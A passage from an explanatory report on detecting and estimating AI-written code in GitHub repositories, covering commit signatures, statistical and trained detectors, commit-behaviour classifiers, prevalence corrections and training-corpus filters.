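The corrected figure is about 650,000 a week, a quarter of the search total. In the census's 2025 sample of message signatures, a quarter of the matches were false. If the same share of the search results were false, about 1.95 million would remain, three times the corrected figure.

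The correction assumes that the missing repositories resemble those in the archive, and they may not. New repositories are more likely to be missing, and they may also contain more work by agents. EconoTimes reports that among repositories created during the *Octoverse* year, those with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits as those without. A few very active new projects could account for much of the remaining gap.

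The size of the search total is at least plausible. GitHub's figures imply about 18 million agent pull requests in March, or 4 million a week, although those probably include private repositories. *Agentic Delegation* counts 7.8 million commits with a Claude trailer, which also suggests that the census is too low. The census's two snapshots contain about 1.7 million Claude Code commits up to April 2026, so the two totals could agree only if most of the commits in *Agentic Delegation* were made later.

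Coverage is therefore the most likely cause, but the published totals can't confirm this. Somebody could test it by looking up the commit IDs from a random sample of the search results in World of Code. If most were absent, coverage would be the cause. If they were present but unmarked, the cause would be the census's detection rules. If the same IDs kept recurring, the search would be counting copies. For now, the census is more useful for comparing kinds of trace than for estimating how many commits agents make.

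### Lower bounds that depend on default settings

RedMonk argues that its numbers can only be too low, because people pass off AI-written code as their own and no marker records it. This is nearly right, but a count can be inflated by false matches, like the people called Claude, and by false signatures, like the Copilot trailers that VS Code added to human-written commits in spring 2026. Otherwise, a signature count is a lower bound on AI use in the repositories it covers. A count can miss even declared use, as with the AIDev pull requests that are labelled human but contain agent identifiers.

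A rising lower bound does not prove that AI use rose at the same rate. RedMonk notes that growth in marked commits could reflect new tools that add trailers as well as more use of AI, and its data cannot separate the two. In the most-depended-on packages, most of the jump in the overall rate came from one tool, Claude Code, whose trailer appeared on 97 commits in December 2025 and 2,037 in March 2026. If Anthropic had shipped Claude Code with the trailer off by default, the count would have missed most of that jump, even if developers had used the agent just as much.

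## Detecting AI authorship from the commit itself

If Claude Code's commit trailer had been off by default, researchers could have recognised its commits only by their content. There are three types of content-based detector. Some measure how predictable the code is to a language model, some learn from labelled code snippets, and some examine the whole commit, including its message and size.

### Scores from a language model

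A language model gives each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it. A statistical detector feeds a piece of code to such a model and turns the probabilities into a single score, with no training on labelled examples. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the n tokens:

L(x) = (1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is e to the power of −L, so predictable code has a high L and a low perplexity. AI-written text tends to be predictable because models usually generate likely tokens. Other detectors in this family use each token's rank among the model's predictions, the model's uncertainty at each step, or the agreement between models.

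People write predictable code too, such as import lists and standard loops. Perturbation detectors therefore compare the code with slightly altered copies. Their score is L for the original minus the average L of the copies. The idea is that a model's own output sits near a peak of probability, so small changes lower its L more than they would for human writing. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* that DetectCodeGPT adapts this method to code by altering the style rather than the content. In their set-up, it inserts random spaces and line breaks.

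Suppose L is −0.8 for the eleven lines Maya's agent wrote and −1.3 on average for the altered copies, a score of 0.5. If a colleague typed a similar fix by hand, L might be −1.4 for the original and −1.5 on average for the copies, a score of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would flag Maya's commit and pass her colleague's.

The threshold is hard to choose. Ji and colleagues report that for one rank-based detector the best value was −18 on news articles and −163 on code comments. For code, they used a threshold derived from DetectCodeGPT's test data and ran the detector on yearly snapshots of eight well-known repositories. In go-github, a library maintained by Google, it flagged 82% of the code in October 2021, only four months after Copilot's technical preview, and 70% in October 2025. The flagged share fell in half of the repositories, although AI tools spread rapidly over those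 years.

Ji and colleagues warn that the early figures are not evidence of real AI use, and suggest that repetitive code and tests may have caused false positives. This explanation fits go-github well, where tests made up 62% of a sample of the flagged code and 98% of the flagged code had near-copies elsewhere in the repository. Ji and colleagues suggest that the decline may reflect changing habits or newer models that write more like people. It could equally reflect a change in how much repetitive code each repository contained, so the decline is hardly better evidence of AI use than the early figures.

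### Classifiers trained on labelled code

A trained classifier converts a snippet into a list of numbers and uses them to compute the probability that AI wrote it. During training, a program adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its answers match the labels on thousands of examples. GPTSniffer, an early detector, started from CodeBERT, a model already trained on source code, and learned to recognise code written by ChatGPT. Later detectors use newer base models and far more data. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains about two million snippets from people and 77 AI models.

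Such classifiers do very well on code that resembles their training data. The same was true of detectors for ordinary prose, but *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that they often fail on text from a model family they were not trained on.

SemEval, a yearly contest for language-processing systems, tested the detection of AI-written code in 2026. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes the data. Entrants trained their systems on 500,000 solutions to algorithmic problems in C++, Python and Java, about 457,000 of them in Python. The test added five more languages, as well as research and production code. The contest scored systems by macro F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for human code and AI code. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

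Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a classifier with several techniques meant to stop it from relying on one generator's habits. Its macro F1 was 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the test. Without such measures the fall can be much steeper. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CodeBERT and saw F1 drop from 0.994 to 0.353. On the unfamiliar code it caught 88% of the AI-written snippets, but only 22% of its flags were right. (The 0.353 follows from those two figures, so it is the F1 for AI code alone and not comparable with the macro scores.)

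The threshold also matters. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned a model with 27 billion parameters. It scored 0.480, about the same as guessing, when they flagged every snippet with a probability above one half. When they flagged only snippets with a probability of one, it scored 0.698 and came tenth of 81 in an unofficial ranking. Someone who runs a detector on an unlabelled repository can't compare thresholds this way and could easily pick the worse one.

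### What happens on unfamiliar code

*AICD Bench* separates the effect of a new programming language from that of a new domain, meaning a different kind of code. Averaged over its detectors, macro F1 was:

| | Language in training data | Language not in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic code, as in training | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Research and general-purpose code | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Detection performance fell far more on a new domain than on a new language. A detector trained on programming exercises is therefore likely to be less reliable on GitHub code.

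The averages probably exaggerate the problem, however, because some of the detectors gave every snippet the same label. The benchmark's scores for random guessing (0.457) and for always choosing the more common class (0.438) imply that the rarer class makes up about 22% of the test. A detector that put every snippet in that class would score 0.180, which is exactly what all six detectors that used features of the code's syntax tree scored. The rarer class is almost certainly the AI-written one, since Orel and colleagues found human snippets that every detector misjudged. If several detectors flag everything as AI-written, it is guaranteed that no AI-written snippet will be missed by every detector. That would explain why Orel and colleagues found none, which they took as a sign that detectors identify AI code effectively.

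No trained detector beat random guessing on this task. Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, scored 0.450, slightly worse than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, got the best score, 0.623, when prompted to reason step by step about each snippet in a 5% sample.

Detectors that only decide whether code is AI-written may handle new generators better than new domains. Orel and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, CodeMirage, in which fine-tuned detectors kept an F1 above 0.8 on code from models absent from their training data. Identifying the model's family is much harder. In *AICD Bench*, the average macro F1 for that task was 0.149 on generators from the training data and 0.046 on new ones. The best detector also misclassified as human-written 48% of the snippets from StarCoder, a model trained largely on open-source code. All of these generators are older than the agents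 that developers use now.

To cover edited code, the benchmark uses four classes: human, AI, hybrid, and "adversarial" code that a model wrote to look human. The best detector reached a macro F1 of 0.617. It labelled only 39% of the hybrid snippets as hybrid, but it labelled just 2% as human and most of the rest as fully AI-written. Skurla and colleagues saw the same confusion between hybrid and AI-written code in their SemEval entry.

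That confusion matters little to a user who only wants to know whether AI was involved at all. The false alarms are more serious, because the detector put 23% of the human snippets in one of the three AI classes. In a collection where 5.9% of the code involved AI, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. "Hybrid" here means only human code that a model completed or rewrote. It excludes agent drafts that a developer repaired, which are a common source of misattributed code.

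### Classifiers of commit behaviour

A commit contains more evidence of authorship than a snippet. A behavioural classifier uses the commit message, the list of changed files, and the lines added and removed to compute features such as the number of words in the message or the share of changes that are additions. From these features, it estimates the probability that an agent made the commit.

Horikawa and colleagues ran the largest test of this approach. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories, in three fifteen-month periods between March 2020 and August 2026. The detection test used 2,704,768 commits from the last period, and agents had signed 5.9% of them. The researchers deleted attribution lines, generation notices, vendors' templates and links to tools, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They then tested each detector only on repositories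 absent from its training data, so that it could not rely on memorising a project's habits.

Their main detector, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, and here it used 32 numerical features. TF-IDF represents each commit by its words, giving more weight to rare ones. They also tried CodeBERT and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, without any fine-tuning, to judge commits directly:

| Detector | Input | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
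|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 32 features | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| TF-IDF | Message and code change | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| TF-IDF | Message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| TF-IDF | Code change only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |
| CodeBERT (sample) | Message and code change | 0.846 | 0.169 | 0.797 |
| CodeBERT (sample) | Code change only | 0.589 | 0.063 | 0.906 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no examples (sample) | Message and code change | 0.797 | 0.154 | 0.710 |
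| GPT-6 Sol, 16 examples (sample) | Message and code change | 0.802 | 0.143 | 0.792 |

The rows marked "sample" come from 4,000 commits, half of them by agents, with precision recalculated for a base rate of 5.9%. GPT-6 Sol did about as well on that sample as XGBoost and TF-IDF, which had ROC AUCs of 0.783 and 0.799. GPT-6 Sol caught more of the agents' commits than either did at its chosen threshold, but it also flagged more human commits. Some of these public commits may also have been in its training data, which would inflate its score. A stronger model might do better, but only if the commit contains enough evidence of who wrote it.

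A stricter threshold does not help much. Of the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 32% came from agents, and these made up only 5% of all agent commits.

### Most of the signal is message length

TF-IDF did as well with the commit message alone as with the message and the code together. XGBoost's ROC AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645 without the message features, while removing any other group of features barely changed it. A much simpler model that used only the counts of message words, changed lines and changed files reached 0.789.

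In the typical repository, Claude Code's median commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for human commits in the same repositories. By Horikawa and colleagues' measure of effect size, a random Claude Code commit in a typical repository would have a longer message than a random human commit about 85% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest difference in the code itself was in the number of distinct tokens added, for which the equivalent figure is only about 63%.

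The researchers paired each agent commit with human commits of similar size (message length, changed lines and changed files) from the same repository, language and month to see what else the detectors had learned. For Claude Code, ROC AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543 with XGBoost and from 0.860 to 0.600 with TF-IDF. Copilot's commits remained somewhat easier to recognise, at 0.692 and 0.737. With the code change alone, TF-IDF performed close to chance for both agents.

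Message length is still a usable clue because Claude Code is wordy, but a developer can easily remove it by adding an instruction to write short, plain messages to the project's `CLAUDE.md` file. Anthropic's undercover mode included an instruction of this kind. Human commit messages have also grown longer since 2020, which narrows the gap between them and Claude Code's.

Other traces can make a detector look better than it is. Copilot often leaves a line reading "Initial plan" in its commits, and 85% of its sampled messages had a co-author trailer, compared with 6% of human ones. Leaving these lines in raised TF-IDF's ROC AUC for Copilot on the size-matched pairs from 0.737 to 0.907. A study that masks only the tools' names could therefore overstate how well its detector recognises AI-written code.

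### New agents and later months

Detectors also have to cope with agents that appear after their training. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by removing one agent at a time from the training data, along with every repository in which it appeared:

| Agent missing from training | XGBoost, ROC AUC | TF-IDF, ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
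| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Google Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

TF-IDF was the best detector when its training data included the agents being tested, but it did little better than guessing on Claude Code when that agent was left out. It had apparently learned words specific to particular products. XGBoost's performance dropped less because long messages and large changes are common to several agents. The high figures for the last three agents are based on few commits, only 75 for Devin.

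Even 0.702 overstates how useful XGBoost would have been to a team that deployed it just before Claude Code became popular. At the threshold that worked best for the known agents, it detected 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or roughly 700 of 141,034.

Performance also drifts over time. An XGBoost model trained on June 2025 data and left unchanged had a ROC AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, which fell to 0.61 in May 2026 and recovered to 0.78 in August. This is probably because projects changed how they merged Copilot's work. The share of Copilot's messages with an "Initial plan" line dropped from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, then rose again. Retraining on more months brought no clear gain for Copilot but helped with Claude Code, where TF-IDF's score for August 2026 rose from 0.631 to 0.801.

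Precision can also change because the base rate changes. With the June 2025 model, precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 because its base rate rose from 0.3% to 10.8%, not because the detector improved. Recall never exceeded 0.091. Anyone who used these flags to track AI use over time would be measuring a mixture of real growth and changes in templates and merge habits.

### Naming one agent among five

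*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a much higher score, an F1 of 97.2%, but for a different task, identifying which of five agents submitted a pull request. Ghaleb trained an XGBoost classifier on 41 features of 33,580 pull requests, all by agents. The classifier had no "human" option, so it would have attributed a pull request written by a person to one of the five agents.

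Telling agents apart is easier than separating agents from people, because each agent is a single product with default templates and fixed patterns, while the human class contains thousands of people who write in their own ways. Copilot, for instance, started 97% of its pull requests with an "Initial plan" commit, and Codex wrote very short messages.

The 97.2% is also an average weighted by each of the five agents' share of the data, and Codex supplied 65% of it. A program that always answered "Codex" would score 51%. If each agent counts equally, Ghaleb's figures average about 89%. The classifier did worst on Claude Code, recognising only 57% of its 458 pull requests.

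Ghaleb's later study, *AgenTag*, removed the agents' signatures (trailers, links, templates and names) before computing features. XGBoost then scored 95.4%, so the signatures had contributed little to the overall result. In a version that used only the text, however, removing them lowered the F1 for Claude Code from 0.717 to 0.446.

*AgenTag* also tested the harder task of separating agents' pull requests from human ones, with equal numbers of each. The balanced F1 was 0.89 with all the evidence, 0.85 with only the title and description, and 0.65 with only the code. The human pull requests came from more popular repositories than the agents' did, so these scores might partly reflect differences between projects. When Ghaleb used only repositories that had both human and agent pull requests, and tested on repositories left out of training, the detector based on titles and descriptions still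 reached 0.81.

Most of the gap between these scores and a precision of one in three comes from the mix of human and AI items in the tests. If 0.89 means the detector catches 89% of the agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of the human ones, its precision at a base rate of 5.9% would be 34%. That is almost the same as the precision of Horikawa and colleagues' best detector, though it would catch far more of the agents' work. With the more cautious score of 0.81, precision would be 21%. At a base rate of 40%, close to the share GitHub reports for pull requests in September 2026, an F1 of 0.89 would correspond to a precision of 84%. But that share includes only pull requests from agents GitHub had already detected, and nobody knows the rate among the rest.

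The two studies got similar results under similar conditions. On balanced data, Horikawa and colleagues' best weighted F1 (an average that weights each class by its size) was 0.780, and they cite 0.769 from *AgenTag* for commit messages. On their full test set, TF-IDF's weighted F1 rose to 0.919, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 0.912, because 94% of the commits have a human label.

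### False alarms that may be correct

*AgenTag* offers some evidence that apparent false alarms can be undeclared AI work. Explicit AI markers appeared in 5.0% of the pull requests labelled human, but its detector had no access to them. The markers appeared in 18.8% of the human-labelled pull requests it scored above 0.5, and in 39.1% of the 87 it scored above 0.9. If these high scores had been random errors, both shares would have been near 5%.

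Ghaleb also read the 40 highest-scoring human-labelled pull requests. Fourteen disclosed the use of AI, and another sixteen had the structured layout and commit style typical of agents. The other ten were inconclusive. People also use templates, so a structured layout is weak evidence, and only the fourteen that disclosed AI use are clear cases.

These rates do not apply to Horikawa and colleagues' data, because their rules had already moved every commit with a recognised signature out of the human class. But any agent commits left in that class could still have a large effect on measured precision. If one in five of TF-IDF's apparent false alarms were unsigned work by agents, its true precision would be 47% instead of 33%.

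Wrong labels also affect training. A detector trained on unsigned agent commits labelled "human" learns to classify similar commits as human, which could lower its recall on the code it is supposed to find. Horikawa and colleagues therefore say they do not know which way the errors bias their results. They plan to inspect high-scoring human commits by hand, but Ghaleb's ten inconclusive cases suggest that an expert with the full record may still be unable to tell who wrote the code.

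## Estimating how much AI-written code is undeclared

Researchers can estimate how many commits AI wrote, even if they can't tell who wrote a particular commit, as long as they know how often their detector errs. For example, if two-thirds of the commits it flags are false positives, but these occur at a steady, known rate, researchers can subtract them and then adjust for the AI-written commits the detector missed.

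### Correcting a detector's count

Let π be the true share of AI-written commits and p the share that the detector flags. Se is its recall, and Sp is the share of human commits that it correctly passes. Flags come from AI commits that the detector catches and human commits that it gets wrong:

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

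The best detector in Horikawa and colleagues' test had a recall of 0.497 and correctly passed 93.73% of human-labelled commits. If it flags 1,000 of 10,000 commits in a new collection, p is 0.10 and π is 0.0373 / 0.4343, or 8.6%. The collection would then contain about 859 AI-written commits. The detector would have flagged 427 of them, and its other 573 flags would be errors. This calculation estimates the total but doesn't show which flags are correct.

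The estimate is fragile, however. If Sp is off by a single percentage point, the result moves by about two:

| Sp | Human commits wrongly flagged | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9273 | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| 0.9373 | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.9473 | 5.3% | 10.6% |

A one-point error in recall moves the estimate by only 0.2 points, but the error could easily be much larger. People who remove signatures may also ask for short commit messages, which are harder for this detector to recognise. If it caught only 30% of their commits, the estimate would be 15.7%. If it flagged 5% of a collection instead of 10%, the formula would give −2.9%, which is impossible and would mean that at least one of the error rates did not apply to that collection. Collecting more commits wouldn't help, because with a million of them, chance variation would account for only about 0.14 points either way.

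Using these error rates to look for undeclared code is also circular. Horikawa and colleagues measured Sp on commits without a recognised signature. If a researcher applied the correction to those same commits, the flagged share would equal 1 − Sp by construction, and the estimate would be zero no matter how many of the commits AI had written.

To avoid this, she needs code that people certainly wrote, most obviously code from before AI tools existed. She then has to assume that the detector flags human code written today about as often as it flags the older code. Two studies that relied on older code got very different results.

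### The estimate of 29% for US Python functions

Daniotti and three colleagues produced the most detailed estimate, published in *Science* in January 2026. They collected every commit that 100,097 GitHub users in the United States made to open-source Python projects, and added random samples of 2,000 developers a year from each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The dataset contained more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers from 2019 through 2024, which yielded about five million functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job).

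Training a classifier required functions of known origin. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable code generators existed. To account for changes in programming style, the training data also included human-written functions from the 2022 and 2024 versions of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

They made the AI examples in two steps. One language model described each human function in English, including the type of its input and output, and a second model wrote a new function from the description without seeing the original. For a 2018 function that counts the non-empty lines in a file, the description might be "takes a file path and returns a whole number, the count of non-empty lines". Each pair of functions does roughly the same job, so the classifier can't tell them apart just by learning that people and AI write different kinds of program. Using two models also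 reduces the chance that the AI version copies quirks of the human one.

They built the classifier on GraphCodeBERT, a pre-trained model that uses a function's tokens, its comments and the way data moves between its variables. It had a ROC AUC of 0.96 on functions left out of its training. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI, but retraining on the newer models' output improved it.

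Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimate that by the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. An earlier version of their study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), put Russia at 15.4% and China at 11.7%. In the United States, the share was 37% among people who had just joined GitHub and 27% among the most experienced users.

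The *Science* abstract introduces the 29% figure with the word "Currently", but the data stop in December 2024, almost two years ago and before most of today's coding agents came into wide use.

The best evidence for the estimate is the timing of the increase. In the 2025 version, the US share starts at 0% in 2020 and rises sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A classifier that misclassified tidy human code as AI code would have flagged a lot of it in 2020, and a gradual change in human style wouldn't produce jumps at those times. The estimate also barely depends on the sample, since the earlier version used 80 million commits by 200,000 developers and produced 30.1%. But both versions use the same method, so any fault in it would affect both.

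Its main weakness is that the researchers built the test functions in the same way as the training functions. The AI examples are unedited, whereas developers often rework a model's output, and the classifier may miss the reworked code. That would make 29% too low. But most of the human examples are from 2018, and the recent ones are exercises rather than project code. If programmers have since adopted habits that the classifier associates with AI, 29% is too high.

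Such errors would leave the US figure somewhere in the twenties if they were only a few points. Suppose the classifier caught 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones. With a true share of 29%, it would flag 33.2% of all functions. If it actually flagged 15% of recent human functions, the same 33.2% would correspond to a true share of 24%. A collapse in accuracy like the one detectors suffered on unfamiliar code in *AICD Bench* would make the US figure meaningless, but then the low estimates at the start of the series in 2020 would be hard to explain.

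Daniotti and colleagues also note that Microsoft and Amazon have reported similar shares for their own code. These figures add little evidence, because they cover mostly private code in many languages, and a company can count an accepted completion as AI-written when a classifier would not.

### Eight repositories where the correction fails

Ji and colleagues, whose study appeared in July 2026, also have an early baseline. Few people used AI coding tools at the time of their first snapshots, in October 2021, so nearly everything that the detector flagged then was presumably human. If so, the flagged share in 2021 is an estimate of 1 − Sp, and the correction can be applied to 2025. The last column does this for four of the repositories, on the generous assumption that the detector catches all AI-written code:

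| Repository | Flagged, October 2021 | Flagged, October 2025 | Corrected AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go-github | 82.2% | 69.6% | −70% |
| Guava | 56.6% | 37.7% | −44% |
| Kafka | 41.4% | 25.7% | −27% |
| Act | 10.6% | 22.2% | 13% |

Three of the four results are impossible, so the detector's false-alarm rate must have fallen in those repositories between 2021 and 2025. The 13% for Act looks reasonable, but the false-alarm rate there could just as easily have risen. If it didn't, and the detector caught only half of the AI-written code, Act's share would be 29%. Ji and colleagues treat the early rates as a baseline for comparing years, but the rates aren't reliable enough even for that.

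Their snapshots also include files that nobody has touched for a decade, while Daniotti and colleagues looked at functions as developers wrote or changed them. Old code would make any rise in AI use look smaller, but it can't produce a fall unless developers removed flagged code or added code that the detector flagged less often.

AI-written comments were no easier to detect. Ji and colleagues tried eight detectors on comments, after setting the thresholds on a collection of known human and AI examples. On that collection, the most accurate detector, Binoculars, caught 553 of 702 AI-written comments but also flagged 71 of 225 human ones. At that rate, it would flag 32% of the comments in a repository where humans wrote them all. Three of the detectors flagged almost every comment in the logging library Zap.

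Two other findings from the study are weak evidence about AI use. Projects run by companies had higher flagged shares than community projects, but Google's go-github and Guava already had their high rates in 2021, so the difference probably comes from the kind of code the projects contain. The researchers also compared flagged code with GPTCloneBench, a collection of code that GPT models produced, and found matches for at most 3.09% of the flagged files in any repository. They suggest that developers may not paste GPT's output directly into projects. But an agent's change to Kafka has no particular reason to resemble a benchmark's examples, so the match rate should be low whether or not developers do this.

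### AI vocabulary in pull-request descriptions

The largest recent figure comes from the text of pull-request descriptions. Louis Abraham, a programmer, collected a sample of these descriptions from GitHub for 2025 and 2026 and used a program to sort them into eight groups by vocabulary. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026, according to the project's readme file, which Gruber (2026) quotes on the technology blog Daring Fireball. On his project page, quoted by hrbrmstr (2026) on the social network Mastodon, Abraham describes this as 45% of "human-attributed" pull requests in the latest month and says the group's typical words will look familiar to users of coding agents.

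The program used a method called k-means. It turns each description into a list of word frequencies, P, and gives each group an average list, Q. It then puts every description in the group with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly Q predicts P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × log [P(w) / Q(w)]

The sum runs over all words w. If "load-bearing" makes up 1% of a description but 0.01% of a group's vocabulary, it adds 0.046 to the divergence (with natural logarithms). For a group where it makes up 0.5%, it adds 0.007, so the word makes the description more likely to be assigned to the second group. The program recomputes the averages after each round and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

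The program grouped the descriptions without labels showing which came from AI, so the result doesn't depend on a list of suspicious words that Abraham chose in advance. However, the groups represent vocabularies, not authors. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* notes that expressions like "load-bearing" and "gated on" come from existing technical fields, and that Claude's style is distinctive in how often it uses them and how it combines them. A single word can't identify an AI author, and people who read agents' prose all day may pick up some of its habits.

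That is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 45% in about eighteen months. A separate count supports the view that AI is responsible. In *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, Wayne (2026) searched for public pull requests with "spine" in the title, a word he had kept noticing in AI-written specifications. He found over 17,000 from January to August 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025. Overall growth in pull requests would explain an increase of only about 1.5 times. Even so, the matches were only about one in 6,500 of the public pull requests in that period. The count is good evidence that writing changed quickly, but it can't be used to estimate the share of text written by AI.

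Even if AI wrote all of the descriptions in Abraham's group, it may not have written the code, because a programmer can fix a bug by hand and ask Claude to describe the fix. The reverse also happens. *Why I think we should write our own PR descriptions*, from the company behind the Laravel web framework, urges developers to write the description themselves even when an agent has done most of the implementation. Some descriptions have two authors. Willison (2026), in *Hide your slop PR descriptions behind &lt;details&gt;&lt;summary&gt;*, explains that Claude Code or Codex now opens most of the pull requests for his projects. He puts a short, carefully chosen introduction at the top and the agent's full text in a collapsed section below it, under the model's name.

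The share of AI-written code could therefore be higher or lower than 45%. If AI wrote the code in 90% of the pull requests in Abraham's group and in 20% of the others, the overall share would be 51.5%. If the figures were 60% and 5%, it would be about 30%. No published study has measured either rate.

"Human-attributed" code may still be declared as AI-written. The phrase most naturally refers to the account that opened the pull request. On that reading, a request that Maya opened with the notice "Generated with Claude Code" in its description could count as human-attributed, even though it credits the agent.

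### A project written entirely by agents

Another way to estimate undeclared code is to find a project whose true AI share is publicly known, compare that with the share declared in its commits, and use the ratio as a multiplier for other projects. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable project. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about what two provers who share quantum entanglement can prove to a verifier. Agents translated a core part of its proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines in 337 files.

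Agents generated all of those lines. People set the milestones, decided what to do when the formal proof disagreed with the published one, and inspected the final definitions. The code is AI-written by any threshold, so any Lean commit in the project that names only a person is misattributed.

The multiplier is the true AI share of commits divided by the declared share. If AI wrote every commit in a project but only a quarter carried an agent's signature, the multiplier would be 4. In July 2026, 5.32% of commits to the most-depended-on packages had an explicit AI marker, so a multiplier of 4 would put their true AI share at about 21%.

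That 21% would be little more than a guess, because the multiplier depends heavily on the tool. When Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit search with AIDev, the search found about 77% of Devin's repositories, which implies a multiplier of 1.3, but so few of Codex's that the multiplier would be about 2,300. Devin's multiplier would turn 5.32% into 7%, and Codex's would turn it into far more than 100%. Lu and colleagues mention that even within one project, work could pass between different models, agent programs and people, each of which may have had its own attribution settings.

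The unit being counted also matters. In a follow-up project, the same group used GPT-6 Astra to produce a second library, of 118,732 lines, through 261 merged pull requests, or about 455 lines per request. A multiplier from work on that scale has no clear meaning for a developer who accepts three lines at a time in her editor and commits them along with lines she wrote herself.

A multiplier also gives an estimate of zero for any project with no signatures, which includes most of the active repositories among the most-depended-on packages. Some of these surely contain AI-written code, but a project whose researchers wrote a paper about their agents is a poor basis for estimating how much.

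### The best-supported range

The best-supported estimates of misattributed code range from about 12% in China to 29% in the United States, as a share of the Python functions that GitHub users in six countries created or substantially changed at the end of 2024. The classifier behind these estimates doesn't distinguish declared from undeclared code, but very few commits carried an agent's signature at that date, so nearly all of the AI-written functions must have been published under a human name alone.

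There is no comparable figure for 2026. AI use and the number of commits with a trailer have both grown a great deal since 2024, so the undeclared share could have risen or fallen. There is also no reliable estimate for other programming languages, or for commits.

GitHub's figure of more than 40% for September 2026 can't fill the gap, because it seems to describe mostly private work. GitHub's numbers imply about 108 million pull requests in March 2026 alone, nearly as many as the 110 million public ones that Wayne's search found in the first eight months of the year. Unless the search missed a great many, most of the pull requests behind the 40% are in private repositories.

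Older code would lower the AI-written share of a training corpus. Suppose that 15% of the Python functions in a corpus date from late 2024 or after, and that AI wrote 29% of those. AI would then have written about 4% of all the Python functions in the corpus. The 15% is invented, and the real proportion would differ between a corpus of long-established libraries and one full of new projects.

Better estimates depend more on measuring detectors' error rates well than on collecting more commits. Volunteers could switch off their agent's signature and let a program on their own machines record which changes the agent made and which they typed. Running a detector on those commits would show how often it catches unsigned AI work and how often it flags code that people write now, which are the two rates needed for the correction. Volunteers may not be typical, especially of developers who want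 to hide their use of AI, but researchers would no longer have to measure undeclared AI code with labels that assume it doesn't exist.

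## What training-data filters remove and what they miss

Builders of code corpora discard most of what they collect. The Stack v3 shrinks from 113.7 terabytes in the full corpus to 15.9 in the training set, but none of its filters targets AI-written code. Other recent pipelines filter in much the same way. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps as language identification, licence and metadata screening, removal of generated or sensitive content, and near-deduplication. *MidTool* (2026), which describes training data for models that use tools, still adapts its filters from StarCoder, a 2023 code model. In these pipelines, "generated" usually means the output of build tools, not of language models.

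### The Stack v3, step by step

The last column of this table is inferred from the rules, since Hugging Face publishes no figures for AI-written code:

| Step | What it removes | Likely effect on AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Forks with fewer than five stars, binary files, files over 5 MB | Kept if it is on the default branch |
| Licences | Files under restrictive licences | Treated like any other code |
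| Exact duplicates | Extra copies of identical files | Mostly kept |
| Near-duplicates | All but one file in each group | Depends on the repository's stars |
| Heuristic filters | Data files, very long lines, files marked as auto-generated | Mostly kept, perhaps favoured |
| Personal data | Names, e-mail addresses, keys, passwords and IP addresses | Kept, possibly without its AI notice |

The crawl accepts original repositories with no stars, so a project generated with an agent over a weekend enters on the same terms as an established library. The cutoff of August 7, 2025 excludes the later growth in agents' work. In that month, only 0.48% of commits to the most-depended-on packages had an AI marker. But AI was already writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, so the crawl must contain a lot of unmarked AI-written code.

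Near-deduplication can remove an agent's work or preserve it. Suppose Maya's file has 1,000 distinct runs of five tokens, and the agent's fix replaces 100 of them with 100 new ones. The old and new versions share 900 of 1,100 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.82, so they count as near-duplicates. The filter keeps the version from the repository with more stars, so the fix is lost if a more popular repository than Maya's still has the old version.

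When stars, forks and licence type don't determine which duplicate to keep, Hugging Face keeps the file from the oldest repository. That probably favours human code a little, although an old repository can contain code an AI agent wrote last week. The Stack v2 (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the opposite tie-break, preferring the file with the latest commit date. If a team applied that rule today, it would increasingly select AI-written versions.

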